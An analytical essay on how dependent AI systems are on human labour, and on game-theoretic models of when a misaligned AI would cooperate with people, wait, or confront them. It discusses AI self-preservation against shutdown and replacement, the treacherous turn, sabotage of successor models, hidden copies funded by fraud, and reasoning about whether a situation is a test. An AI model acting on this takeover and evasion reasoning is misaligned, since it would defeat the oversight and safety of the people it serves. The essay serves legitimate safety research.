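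Lee believes that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip plants and that people stay mainly to fix what breaks. Neither he nor Cotra has a figure for this. Cotra suggests a research project to find out how automated the work is today at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced AI chips.

Mining and transport pose a different problem, because the work is scattered. Lee points out that if a plant needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. A machine might do 99% of such a job, but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

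### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed testing whether an AI population is self-sufficient by asking whether the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

An AI could be intelligent enough to pass this test but fail it for lack of robots. If people had kept building and repairing the power stations themselves, there might be no robots in place to take over when those people died. The definition also requires growth. An AI could at first improve its software to fit more copies onto the same chips, but it would eventually have to do more mining and building, generate more power, and later invent substitutes for whatever ran short. An AI could therefore keep running for decades after humanity died out without being self-sufficient.

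Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from how long each expects adoption to take. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee allows ten to twenty years just to get from one robot with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot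 since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee can't name a technical breakthrough whose absence would explain the delay.

### Robot bodies

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because their AI is bad. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks their bodies are bad too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

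Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned that robot hands might make up for a poor sense of touch by combining pressure sensors with infrared, as self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding lidar and radar. Lee concedes that many cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Durability is the stronger half of his case, because he has no similar answer for it and a robot that breaks every week adds to the work other robots have to do.

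The number of robots is growing fast. The latest count, in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), is more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Counts for the first half of the year differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100, and the industry report in Global Times reports over 40,000 from China alone.

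The robots' uses matter more here than their number. According to Counterpoint, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 machines in six months. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because "commercial" can include robots that perform for customers. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

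In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They find that the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots. More dexterous hands could increase the number of reducers per robot threefold or more, so Lee's concern about hands also affects how many robots can be built.

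They suppose that demand takes off at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could then clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At ten million a year, reaching Lee's lower figure of 100 million would take another ten years even if none broke. Building the millions of bodies that Cotra talks of needing would take a year or less at that rate. Their forecasts therefore depend as much on how many robots an AI economy would need as on how fast factories can build them.

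These projections leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production considerably. They also assume that people run the factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them, so AI systems would at first need people to make the robots that might end their dependence on people.

### Unwritten knowledge and other routes

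Cotra thinks AI might become so good at learning that it could learn chip workers' jobs even if companies never train it on what those workers know. It could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is plausible for many jobs, but in a chip plant each trial uses up materials and machine time. The AI would learn much faster while experienced workers were still there to explain its mistakes.

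Collier asked about the thousands of less profitable inputs further up the supply chain, which nobody has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. The comparison is weaker for physical work, because language models learned from a huge stock of existing text and there is no equivalent stock of recordings of what hands feel. Collier summarised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that people don't even have the sensors to make such recordings.

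Much work could also be automated without humanoids. Toyota thinks it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of which would be conventional industrial machines (La Opinión, *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028*, 2026). Lee expects this pattern to continue, with a specialised machine doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person carrying parts to it or repairing it. He would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people remained essential, whereas Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency.

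A more exotic route would need neither kind of robot. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research until it produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. They disagree about how quickly an intelligence far beyond any human could invent new technology, and figures on robot production can't settle that.

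### Rebuilding from salvage

An AI may not need to be self-sufficient to survive humanity's death. Some writers on AI risk argue that a small stock of robots would be enough, since the AI would inherit everything people had made, including solar panels on roofs, cars full of motors, and millions of new chips in warehouses. In their scenario, a single remotely controlled robot could build a crude second robot from car parts, the two could build two more, and the four could build another four.

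Sceptics answer that robots made from scrap would be less precise than the originals, and that the originals would wear out while making them. Suppose the first robot builds three copies before it fails, but each copy can build only 80% as many as the robot that made it. Robots in the second generation then build 2.4 copies each, those in the third 1.9, and those in the sixth just under one. The population peaks at about 26 robots, then shrinks. If the robots could instead repair one proper factory and use its tools, each generation might be as good as the last or better, and the growth could continue. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the quality of the copies matters more than the number of robots at the start.

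The two sides also disagree about how much computing power each robot would need. If controlling one took thousands of the best chips, the AI might run out of usable chips before it could make new ones, but if a chip from a self-driving car were enough, salvaged chips could run a large workforce of robots. Defenders of the salvage route add that better software would let the AI do more with the chips it had, and that it might make new chips by simpler methods that people reject as too slow, such as drawing circuits with a beam of electrons.

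Destroying something usually takes less skill than replacing it, so an AI able to kill everyone would not necessarily be able to rebuild afterwards, though one defender thinks it probably could. The evidence on chip lifetimes partly supports the defenders, since an AI that kept its power on could expect years of computing from existing hardware. But one sceptic doubts that even 10,000 robots would make it easy to survive more than a few years and go on to build new chips. Nobody has tried anything similar, so the plan would be untested, and an AI that could wait until it was self-sufficient would be safer doing so.

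### Partial independence

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will probably matter more for policy. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she measures them by how a sector's output would change if people stopped working in it. Farm output would fall by 100%, because today's tractors and harvesters can't run a farm alone.

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines alone could produce something, however little.
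- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the people would increase output.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, though she expects today's agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to do all of it themselves. She expects AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes chip plants and power stations, would follow once companies had put AI and robots in enough places.

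Chip production could be enough to keep an AI running but not enough for it to grow. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, and 9% of them fail each year. Chip plants make 5 million a year with people's help but only 500,000 without it. If people disappeared, 900,000 chips would fail in the first year and 500,000 would replace them. The total would fall until failures matched production, at about 5.6 million chips. An AI that needed no more than that could carry on indefinitely if the plants kept working, even though chip production had fallen by 90%.

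Another way to measure dependence is to count the people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now sustain the world's AI systems. She asked Lee about a future in which robots did most of the physical work and a thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thought that, if the people were willing, an AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether. But he thought this would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world.

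The number of workers an AI needs affects how easily it could obtain them. Coercing ten million people in dozens of countries would be very hard, but a few hundred or a few thousand would be much easier to threaten, pay or persuade. Cotra thinks that once so few are needed, they become an important part of any takeover scenario. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs for them.

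Even if an AI needed tens of millions of workers, they would be less than 1% of humanity. The number is larger if it includes the farmers, doctors and teachers who keep those workers alive and train their successors. But as that number falls, an AI's need for human labour gives it a reason to protect fewer people.

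## When holding back pays, and when it only means waiting

An AI that depends on people risks being shut down if it cooperates with them, and losing what they supply if it attacks. A rational AI's choice depends on the size of each risk, how much it values the future, and whether its position will improve with time.

### Saklakov's model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI that can either cooperate with a single human authority or confront it. While the AI cooperates, it receives a reward r in each time step it runs, and people shut it down for good with probability p per step. It discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step. If it confronts people, it loses a one-off amount C and the current step's reward, but it then receives r in every later step and nobody can stop it.

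If the AI cooperates, a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, and the AI has a (1 − p)^t chance of still running to collect it. Adding up all the steps gives

Value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

After a confrontation only the discount reduces later rewards, so

Value of confronting = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. Confronting is therefore the better choice if C is below 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% risk, because the risk recurs at every step and nearly halves the value of its future.

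A less patient AI would give up much less reward to remove the risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, it would give up at most 3.74 steps of reward. With γ = 0.5, it cooperates even if the risk is 50% and C is zero, since cooperating is worth 1.33 and confronting only 1. When C is zero, confrontation is worth more than cooperation if γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk. By the same formula, an AI with γ = 0.99 would leave people alone if the risk were below about 1 in 10,000 per step, because it loses one step's reward by confronting them even when C is zero.

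Saklakov's general conclusion is stronger than these formulas support. He argues that a misaligned AI will almost always want to remove the threat of shutdown, whatever its goal, and bases this on the theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents with random rewards. That theorem leaves out the losses from a fight, which can reverse the AI's decision in Saklakov's own examples.

He represents an aligned AI by making C so large that no gain could outweigh it, so this AI holds back whatever the other numbers are. A misaligned AI holds back only while the numbers make restraint the better option, which is why instrumental restraint is a weaker protection than alignment.

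### Adding failure and dependence

Saklakov's model includes two assumptions that favour attack: a confrontation always succeeds, and afterwards the AI runs forever without anyone to supply it. He acknowledges that the first is a simplification, but his model does not include dependence on human labour.

The remaining calculations extend Saklakov's formulas but are not his own. Unless otherwise noted, they keep r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. They also set C to zero, so that only failure and the loss of suppliers count against an attack.

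Suppose first that an attack may fail, and that people shut the AI down if it does. If the AI believes an attack has probability q of success, the attack is worth 99q to it. This exceeds the 50.25 it expects from cooperating only if q is above about 51%, so an AI with even odds would cooperate. Shulman (2010) argued more generally, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, that an AI with poorer odds against humanity has less motive to fight. The choice depends on whether conflict or cooperation has the higher expected utility, so people can make an attack less likely by making cooperation more rewarding as well as by improving their defences.

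Now suppose that the attack is certain to succeed, but the AI's hardware then lasts only T steps because nobody replaces it. Attacking is the better choice for the AI if T is at least 71. This limited lifespan is enough because rewards more than 70 steps away count for less than half their full value, and the AI might not have survived to receive them even if it hadn't attacked.

Whether 71 steps is a long time depends on the length of a step. If a step is a month, the shutdown risk is about 11% a year and the hardware has to last almost six years, which is within the range of estimates for the lifespan of AI chips. If a step is a week, the hardware has to last only about 16 months, but the shutdown risk rises to 41% a year.

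Hardware usually fails a little at a time. Suppose the AI's output is proportional to the number of chips still working. Attacking then replaces the risk of shutdown with a gradual loss of output, and is better than cooperating only if the AI loses less than about 0.96% of its chips per step. At the failure rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, about 9% a year, attacking is worth 55.3 with monthly steps, slightly more than cooperating. At 2% a month, the lower of IBM's reported rates, it is worth 32.6. Both figures assume that the power stays on and the network never needs an engineer, so the comparison is less favourable to attack for an AI that can't do its own repairs.

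### Waiting for independence

So far the AI has had to attack now or never. Saklakov shows that no other plan is worth considering in his model, because delay adds risk without changing the odds of success or what the AI would lose by attacking. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve the odds or reduce the losses. Waiting could do both for an AI that depends on people.

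Suppose the AI needs people to survive today but will be self-sufficient after 20 steps. It could cooperate for those 20 steps and then confront people. The 20 steps of cooperation are worth 16.6. The confrontation is worth 99 at the time, but the discount and the risk of earlier shutdown reduce its present value to 66.2. The whole plan is worth about 82.9, more than the 50.25 from never confronting people.

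The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Steps until the AI is self-sufficient | Value of cooperating until then and confronting afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 20 | 82.9 |
| 50 | 68.1 |
| 100 | 56.8 |
| Never | 50.25 (the AI never confronts) |

A longer delay makes the plan less valuable, but still better than permanent cooperation. If these values hold, the dispute over whether self-sufficiency is years or decades away matters for how long an AI's restraint would last, but not for whether the restraint would end.

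Dependence protects people well in the meantime. An AI that can become self-sufficient by waiting 20 steps has less reason to risk an early attack. Its existing hardware would have to last 181 steps, instead of 71, for an immediate attack to be the better choice. An AI that could be sure of victory by waiting 20 steps would attack today only if its chance of success were already above 84%.

In practice, the AI's odds of success would probably improve gradually, and it would have to decide when to stop waiting. Each extra step of waiting brings one more reward but lowers the value of the attack by about 2%, through the discount and the risk of shutdown. If the AI's chance of success is 60%, waiting another step is worthwhile as long as that chance will rise by at least 0.2 percentage points. At 90%, it has to rise by at least 0.8 points. A rational AI would therefore attack when its odds were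 good and had nearly stopped improving, rather than wait for certainty.

This is a numerical version of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which, over decades, smarter machines cause fewer accidents and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They test a promising new system in a closed environment, find that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and release it.

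An AI with no wish to confront anyone and an AI that plans to do so in 20 steps may behave identically until then. Testers can't tell which one they have from its good behaviour during that time, unless it makes mistakes or they can examine its reasoning. And if more capable systems are better at recognising when waiting is to their advantage, behaviour could improve with intelligence only because more of them are waiting.

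Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI might not even try to survive. If it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals, it could malfunction in some reassuring way and let them shut it down, so that they would trust the next system more. The model above can't represent this case because it treats shutdown as worth nothing to the AI. The argument for restraint also misses it, because it assumes that an AI must survive to achieve its goals.

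A turn could also happen without any earlier plan. Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier cooperation was sincere, in the sense that it knew of no better way to achieve its goal, so a search for hidden plans would have found nothing.

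The Alignment Forum's page on the *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to resist shutdown or a change of goals. An AI that relies on human labour must also be able to keep itself running after it wins. It might be able to defeat people years before it could do without them, and the argument for restraint matters most during those years.

### What would make an AI act sooner

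The most direct reason to hurry is a greater risk of shutdown. If the risk rises from 1% to 5% per step, the value of waiting 20 steps falls from 82.9 to 40.9. The AI would then attack today if its chance of success were above 41%, down from 84%.

In the second half of his paper, Saklakov lets the human authority choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, he argues, people who know this will act first, and an AI that expects this has no reason to hold back. He keeps the AI's incentive fixed in the formal analysis but notes that expecting an attack would in effect raise p. A public plan to shut down an AI before it becomes self-sufficient could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless people could carry out the plan quickly or offer the AI something better.

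Some people who debate AI takeover point out that an AI could also act before it is self-sufficient, if it is confident enough that it could build what it lacks later. It could take fuel and electricity from human uses first and build chip factories in a later year. On this view, the AI weighs the risk that people will destroy it or launch a rival AI if it waits against the risk that it won't manage to rebuild in time if it acts early.

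Suppose the AI in this model was sure that it could rebuild, but would produce nothing of value to itself while rebuilding. It would accept up to 67 steps without output if its only alternative was permanent cooperation, but only 17 if it could become self-sufficient by waiting 20 steps. This tolerance for disruption weakens the argument for restraint, although the example takes for granted the hardest part, which is rebuilding successfully.

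Suppose that in each step an AI faces a 4% chance that a rival AI seizes every computer and halts all other systems. If attacking people would also stop rivals from appearing, the AI needs only a 17% chance of success to prefer attacking now to permanent cooperation. If the rival could still appear after the attack, the AI needs an 88% chance, because defeating people would leave the larger danger in place. So an AI has a strong reason to act early if the rival is still in development and depends on human engineers, but much less reason if the rival is already running independently.

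One proposed alternative is for the AI to avoid both shutdown and war by earning money online, honestly or by fraud, paying its own server bills in cryptocurrency, and running hidden copies in many places. If this cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, living quietly among people would be worth 91, and the AI would need a 92% chance of success before it preferred to attack. Such an AI would benefit from the survival of human society. It would avoid confrontation, but it would not be well behaved, because it would have escaped human control. A powerful rival might also still find it.

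An AI may have no reason to delay harm that leaves the supplies it depends on intact. Suppose a theft would earn the AI one extra step's reward, and people would shut it down at once if they traced the theft to it. An AI that never plans to confront anyone would steal if the chance of discovery was below about 2%. One that expects to be self-sufficient in 20 steps would steal only if the chance was below about 1.2%, because it would lose a more valuable future if discovered. An AI that is waiting to attack therefore has reason to behave better in small matters than one that is not.

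### Fear of being tested

An AI that sees an opportunity to escape or attack may suspect that its developers staged it as a test. If people shut down any AI that fails such a test, the AI has to count the chance of a test as a chance of failure. It then holds back from an otherwise certain victory if it thinks the probability of a test is above about 49%.

Turchin (2021) tries to encourage this suspicion in *Message to Any Future AI*, which gives hostile AI systems that might one day read it dozens of self-interested reasons to spare humanity. He suggests that an AI should put the chance that it lives in a simulation at 50% or more, the chance that the simulation is a test of its behaviour at 10%, and the chance that the test is about its treatment of its creators at 10%. Multiplied together, these give at least a 0.5% chance that the AI is in a simulation that tests how it treats its creators.

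A 0.5% chance of punishment would do little to stop an attack in the model, because it lowers the value of certain victory only from 99 to 98.5. Turchin relies on a different comparison, in which an AI that already has vast resources could treat people well using less than a millionth of those resources. When the AI would give up so little, even a 0.5% chance of punishment is worth guarding against. But a young AI that people might shut down tomorrow could have to give up its best chance of victory, which is a far greater loss than a millionth of what it has.

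Turchin includes Donald Hobson's objection that an AI which cares only about the real world has nothing to lose in a simulation, so it will act as though its world is real even if it doubts this. In the model, that doubt reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, so the choice doesn't change. Turchin answers that developers may test an AI in a simulation before they release a copy into the real world. An AI that cared about the real world would then have to behave well in the test for its copy to be released.

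That is a good answer for ordinary safety testing, and it doesn't depend on speculation about the nature of the universe. But it works only while the AI can't tell a test from real use. Turchin hopes to prolong the AI's doubt by having developers disguise its age and abilities, so that even an AI that believed it ruled the galaxy might still be in a test. He also proposes hidden circuit breakers that would trip if an AI began to look for them. An AI couldn't safely check whether they existed, but the threat would be more credible if developers built some.

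### Fear of its own successors

An AI that hoped to overpower people would usually benefit from becoming more capable first. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that the risk might deter it. Salib applies the standard reasons for fearing advanced AI to an AI deciding whether to build a better one. The new system might have different goals, would have reason to gather resources, and would be hard to align, so it would pose the same kind of threat to its maker that the maker poses to people.

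Salib thinks an AI can't solve this problem by trying to give its successor the same goal, even if it copies the exact formula that its developers used to reward it. Suppose the formula rewarded the first AI for making paperclips, and the AI came to care about bending metal into the right shape because that was how it earned the reward. A successor trained on the same formula might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to care about casting. The successor would still earn a high reward, but the first AI's metal would go to a system that didn't care about bending it.

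An AI could avoid retraining by copying itself exactly, but if each copy wants *itself* to bend the most metal, the copies are competing with each other. On Salib's account, faster hardware is the safest improvement, but the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, and people would be more likely to notice that.

Whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument but very few can improve the best AI systems. He thinks alignment is hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is also aligned. If so, an AI able to improve itself would already know the danger and would stop at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment. If alignment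 turned out to be the easier problem, the AI would not need to pause, but people would probably solve it too.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to improve itself, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting a long peace, because people can keep building better systems whatever the existing ones prefer. Salib himself suggests that AIs might try to stop researchers from doing so by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code and damaging their hardware. He adds that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, which gives a current model another reason to prevent its replacement.

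If an AI knew that people would replace it after ten more steps, cooperating would be worth only 9.15, and an attack with just over a 9% chance of success would be better. The prospect of being replaced by a successor, which discourages an AI from improving itself, could therefore also push it towards an early confrontation.

An AI can also become independent of people without becoming more intelligent. If companies build enough robots and automate enough factories for their own profit, even an AI that had refused every improvement to its own mind could eventually be operating in an economy that no longer needed people.

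### Turchin's reasons to spare humanity

Turchin argues that an AI should never exterminate people, even if it could. One of his reasons is that people are useful to a young AI at the same time as they are dangerous to it. While it depends on their power stations, killing them would also destroy the AI. He expects that by the time it no longer needs people, it will exist as something like a cloud of tiny machines in the ocean that no human weapon could destroy, so killing them would be pointless. He thinks the period when it no longer needs people but they could still destroy it would be very short or nonexistent.

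This depends heavily on the kind of technology that makes the AI independent. Machines hidden in the ocean might well be beyond people's reach, but people could still bomb power stations, mines and chip factories run by ordinary robots, or cut their cables. An AI that became self-sufficient this second way could go through a long period in which it no longer needed people but still had reason to fear them.

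Turchin's argument from irreversibility is more general. An AI can later reverse a decision to spare humanity, but not a decision to destroy it. As the AI keeps learning, it may discover a use for people that it can't yet imagine. The *epistle to the successor*, another message to a future AI, makes the same appeal and adds that bringing humanity back would probably take a lot of resources. But while people can still shut the AI down or build a rival, sparing them can also limit its options. The argument is much stronger once people are no longer a threat.

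Turchin lists some ways people could be useful to an AI. They could help it simulate the history that produced it, and so estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet. They could be valuable in trade with such aliens, or do work that suits self-repairing bodies. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* similarly describes human civilisation as training data that an AI might need in a contest with a rival from elsewhere in the universe, but ranks preserving it below the AI's own survival. These uses are speculative, and many require only records, brain scans or a small group of people. Turchin accepts something close to this when he asks an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing or scanning people's brains.

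Turchin's most persuasive point is that keeping people alive would take few resources. He allows ten tons of material per person for a space habitat, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, so a very small reason to keep people could outweigh the value of the matter their habitat would use. However, this calculation covers only a habitat. Turchin also recommends preserving the whole Earth, but he calls that the most resource-intensive strategy in an AI's early development and says the planet would be doomed if an AI were in a hurry to build on an astronomical scale.

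He estimates about a 1% chance that his message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer. Even an AI that accepted every argument on his list could take control of the world.

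## Bargaining between people and AI as dependence declines

An AI's gains from attacking or holding back depend partly on how people respond. They might offer it computing power, threaten its data centres or stop building its successors. Peace is possible if both sides prefer some agreement to a fight. But the agreement can still leave people worse off than they were before AI, and this becomes more likely as the AI needs them less.

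### Reasons to expect coexistence

Some people expect humans and AI to coexist because coexistence is common in nature, even between species of very unequal power. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents close to their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make extermination easier, but also avoidance and cooperation.

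The analogy to relations between species is a good answer to the claim that power by itself leads to violence, but it is a poor guide to how likely violence is. Most pairs of species get along because they want different things, and the species alive today don't include those that people have driven to extinction. People who use the analogy accept that humans have destroyed rainforest species without hostility towards them. An AI that wanted land or electricity could also harm people without being hostile to them.

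*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms. A misaligned AI under strict control has reason to deceive people and try to escape. If it could pursue its goals openly within the law, it would gain less by deceiving them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) attributes another argument to Barnett, that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. People who want only a comfortable life need few resources, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. An independent AI would no longer have a motive to harm people to make them work, but it would also lose its selfish reason to keep them alive.

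Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a more detailed case for rights. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so the developer has reason to reprogram the AI or switch it off. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

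Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 5 to each side and war is worth 2. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 10, and its victim gets nothing. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (10 rather than 5) and against a hostile one (2 rather than 0), so both sides attack and each gets 2.

Salib and Goldstein think two simpler legal changes would fail. The threat of punishment would add little deterrence if the AI already expected people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would help the AI only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

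They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as one in which people supply computing power and an AI supplies a cure for a cancer. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a war would end all future trade.

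In the example, suppose that trade adds 1 to each side's payoff in every period of peace and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Future trade is then worth 10 to each side, which raises the value of peace to 15. A side now does better by staying peaceful if it expects peace from the other, but it still does better by attacking first if it expects an attack. The two sides therefore need some trust as well as enforceable contracts.

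Peace in the example also depends on the AI's gain from trade. If that gain falls below 0.5 per period, the AI again does better by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

### Whether people would have anything to sell

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have almost no use for people, because people are useful for many things but are rarely the best means to any of them. A person and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use an AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI does alone. Even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that were more varied than people and used less energy.

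The usual economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that the gains from trade depend on what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose an AI needs a site inspected. Doing the job itself would take an hour of computing that it could otherwise spend on research worth $1,000. A person would need ten hours, but the AI still gains by hiring them for any amount under $1,000. Salib and Goldstein use this reasoning to argue that people could keep trading with AIs that outperformed them at every valuable task.

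The example leaves out the resources the person uses. If the energy that supports the inspector for those ten hours could instead run two more hours of computing, the AI could do the inspection in one hour and extra research in the other. The AI would then gain more by taking the energy than by hiring the person. Mohseni notes that Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs, makes an exception for this case.

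Yudkowsky and Soares set too high a standard when they ask whether people are the *best* means to something. People can be worth keeping without being the best at anything, as long as they add more than the AI could get by using their resources another way. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI learns to do without people.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni uses a mathematical model to find out when this condition fails. His paper and Lo and Zhao's paper on natural selection among AIs, also from November 2026, both report what follows from certain assumptions. Neither contains observations of real AI systems bargaining or evolving.

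In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. Three quantities determine whether the arrangement can benefit both sides:

- **θ** is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's help. It runs from 0 for full dependence to 1 for full independence.
- **x̄** is the share that people need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure working for the AI.
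- **x_h** is the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI.

An AI that does not care about people compares what it can produce with and without them. Alone, it has all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity, so it produces κθ, where κ is its output per unit of resources at full productivity. If it leaves people a share x of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Sharing therefore benefits the AI only if x is less than 1 − θ.

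The cheapest way for the AI to keep its full productivity is to give people exactly x̄, so it gains from sustaining them while θ is below 1 − x̄. But people are better off than before AI only if they get more than x_h. Both sides can be better off only while

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Capability κ has cancelled out. If an AI becomes a thousand times more productive but no more independent, the limit stays where it was.

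Mohseni calculates x_h by measuring people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and people had all the resources, so their welfare was about 0.63. With AI, they can reach the same level with a share of 1/s, which is x_h. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, s is 4 and x_h is 0.25, so mutual benefit ends at θ = 0.75. If x̄ is 0.10, the AI still gains from sustaining people up to θ = 0.90.

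Between those two values, the AI has a selfish reason to keep people alive and working, but not to keep them as well off as they were. Suppose that κ is 100 and θ is 0.80. The AI would have 80 if it worked alone, or 90 if it worked with people and gave them a 10% share. Giving them the 25% they need to stay as well off would leave it with 75, so it would give them at most 20%, which would reduce their welfare to 0.55. Instrumental restraint would still protect people from extermination, as the argument from dependence implies, but the AI would make them poorer.

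The comparison with bees has a similar limit. Mohseni points out that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after acquiring a pathway that made them unnecessary. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Very unequal partnerships can last if the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock, but people who hope for partnership with AI do not usually have that kind of arrangement in mind.

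### How the gains are divided

People may not benefit even while mutual benefit is possible. Mohseni uses a standard rule from bargaining theory, in which the two sides settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains, weighted by their bargaining power. Each side measures its gain against what it would get if talks failed. If they did fail, people could end up with less than they had before AI, since they might lose a war or be outbid for land and energy.

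The table applies this rule to the example above, assuming that the two sides have equal bargaining power and that people would lose half their pre-AI welfare if talks failed.

| AI's independence (θ) | People's share of resources | People's welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 26% higher |
| 0.25 | 34% | 17% higher |
| 0.50 | 26% | 3% higher |
| 0.75 | 17% | 23% lower |
| 0.85 | 12% | 39% lower |
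| 0.90 or more | No agreement | 50% lower |

On these assumptions, people become worse off than before AI once θ passes about 0.54, well before mutual benefit becomes impossible. If the AI had all the bargaining power, it would give them only 10% even at θ = 0, because that would be enough to keep them working. But if people lost nothing when talks failed, they would refuse any deal that left them worse off than before AI, so they would keep at least their old standard of living throughout.

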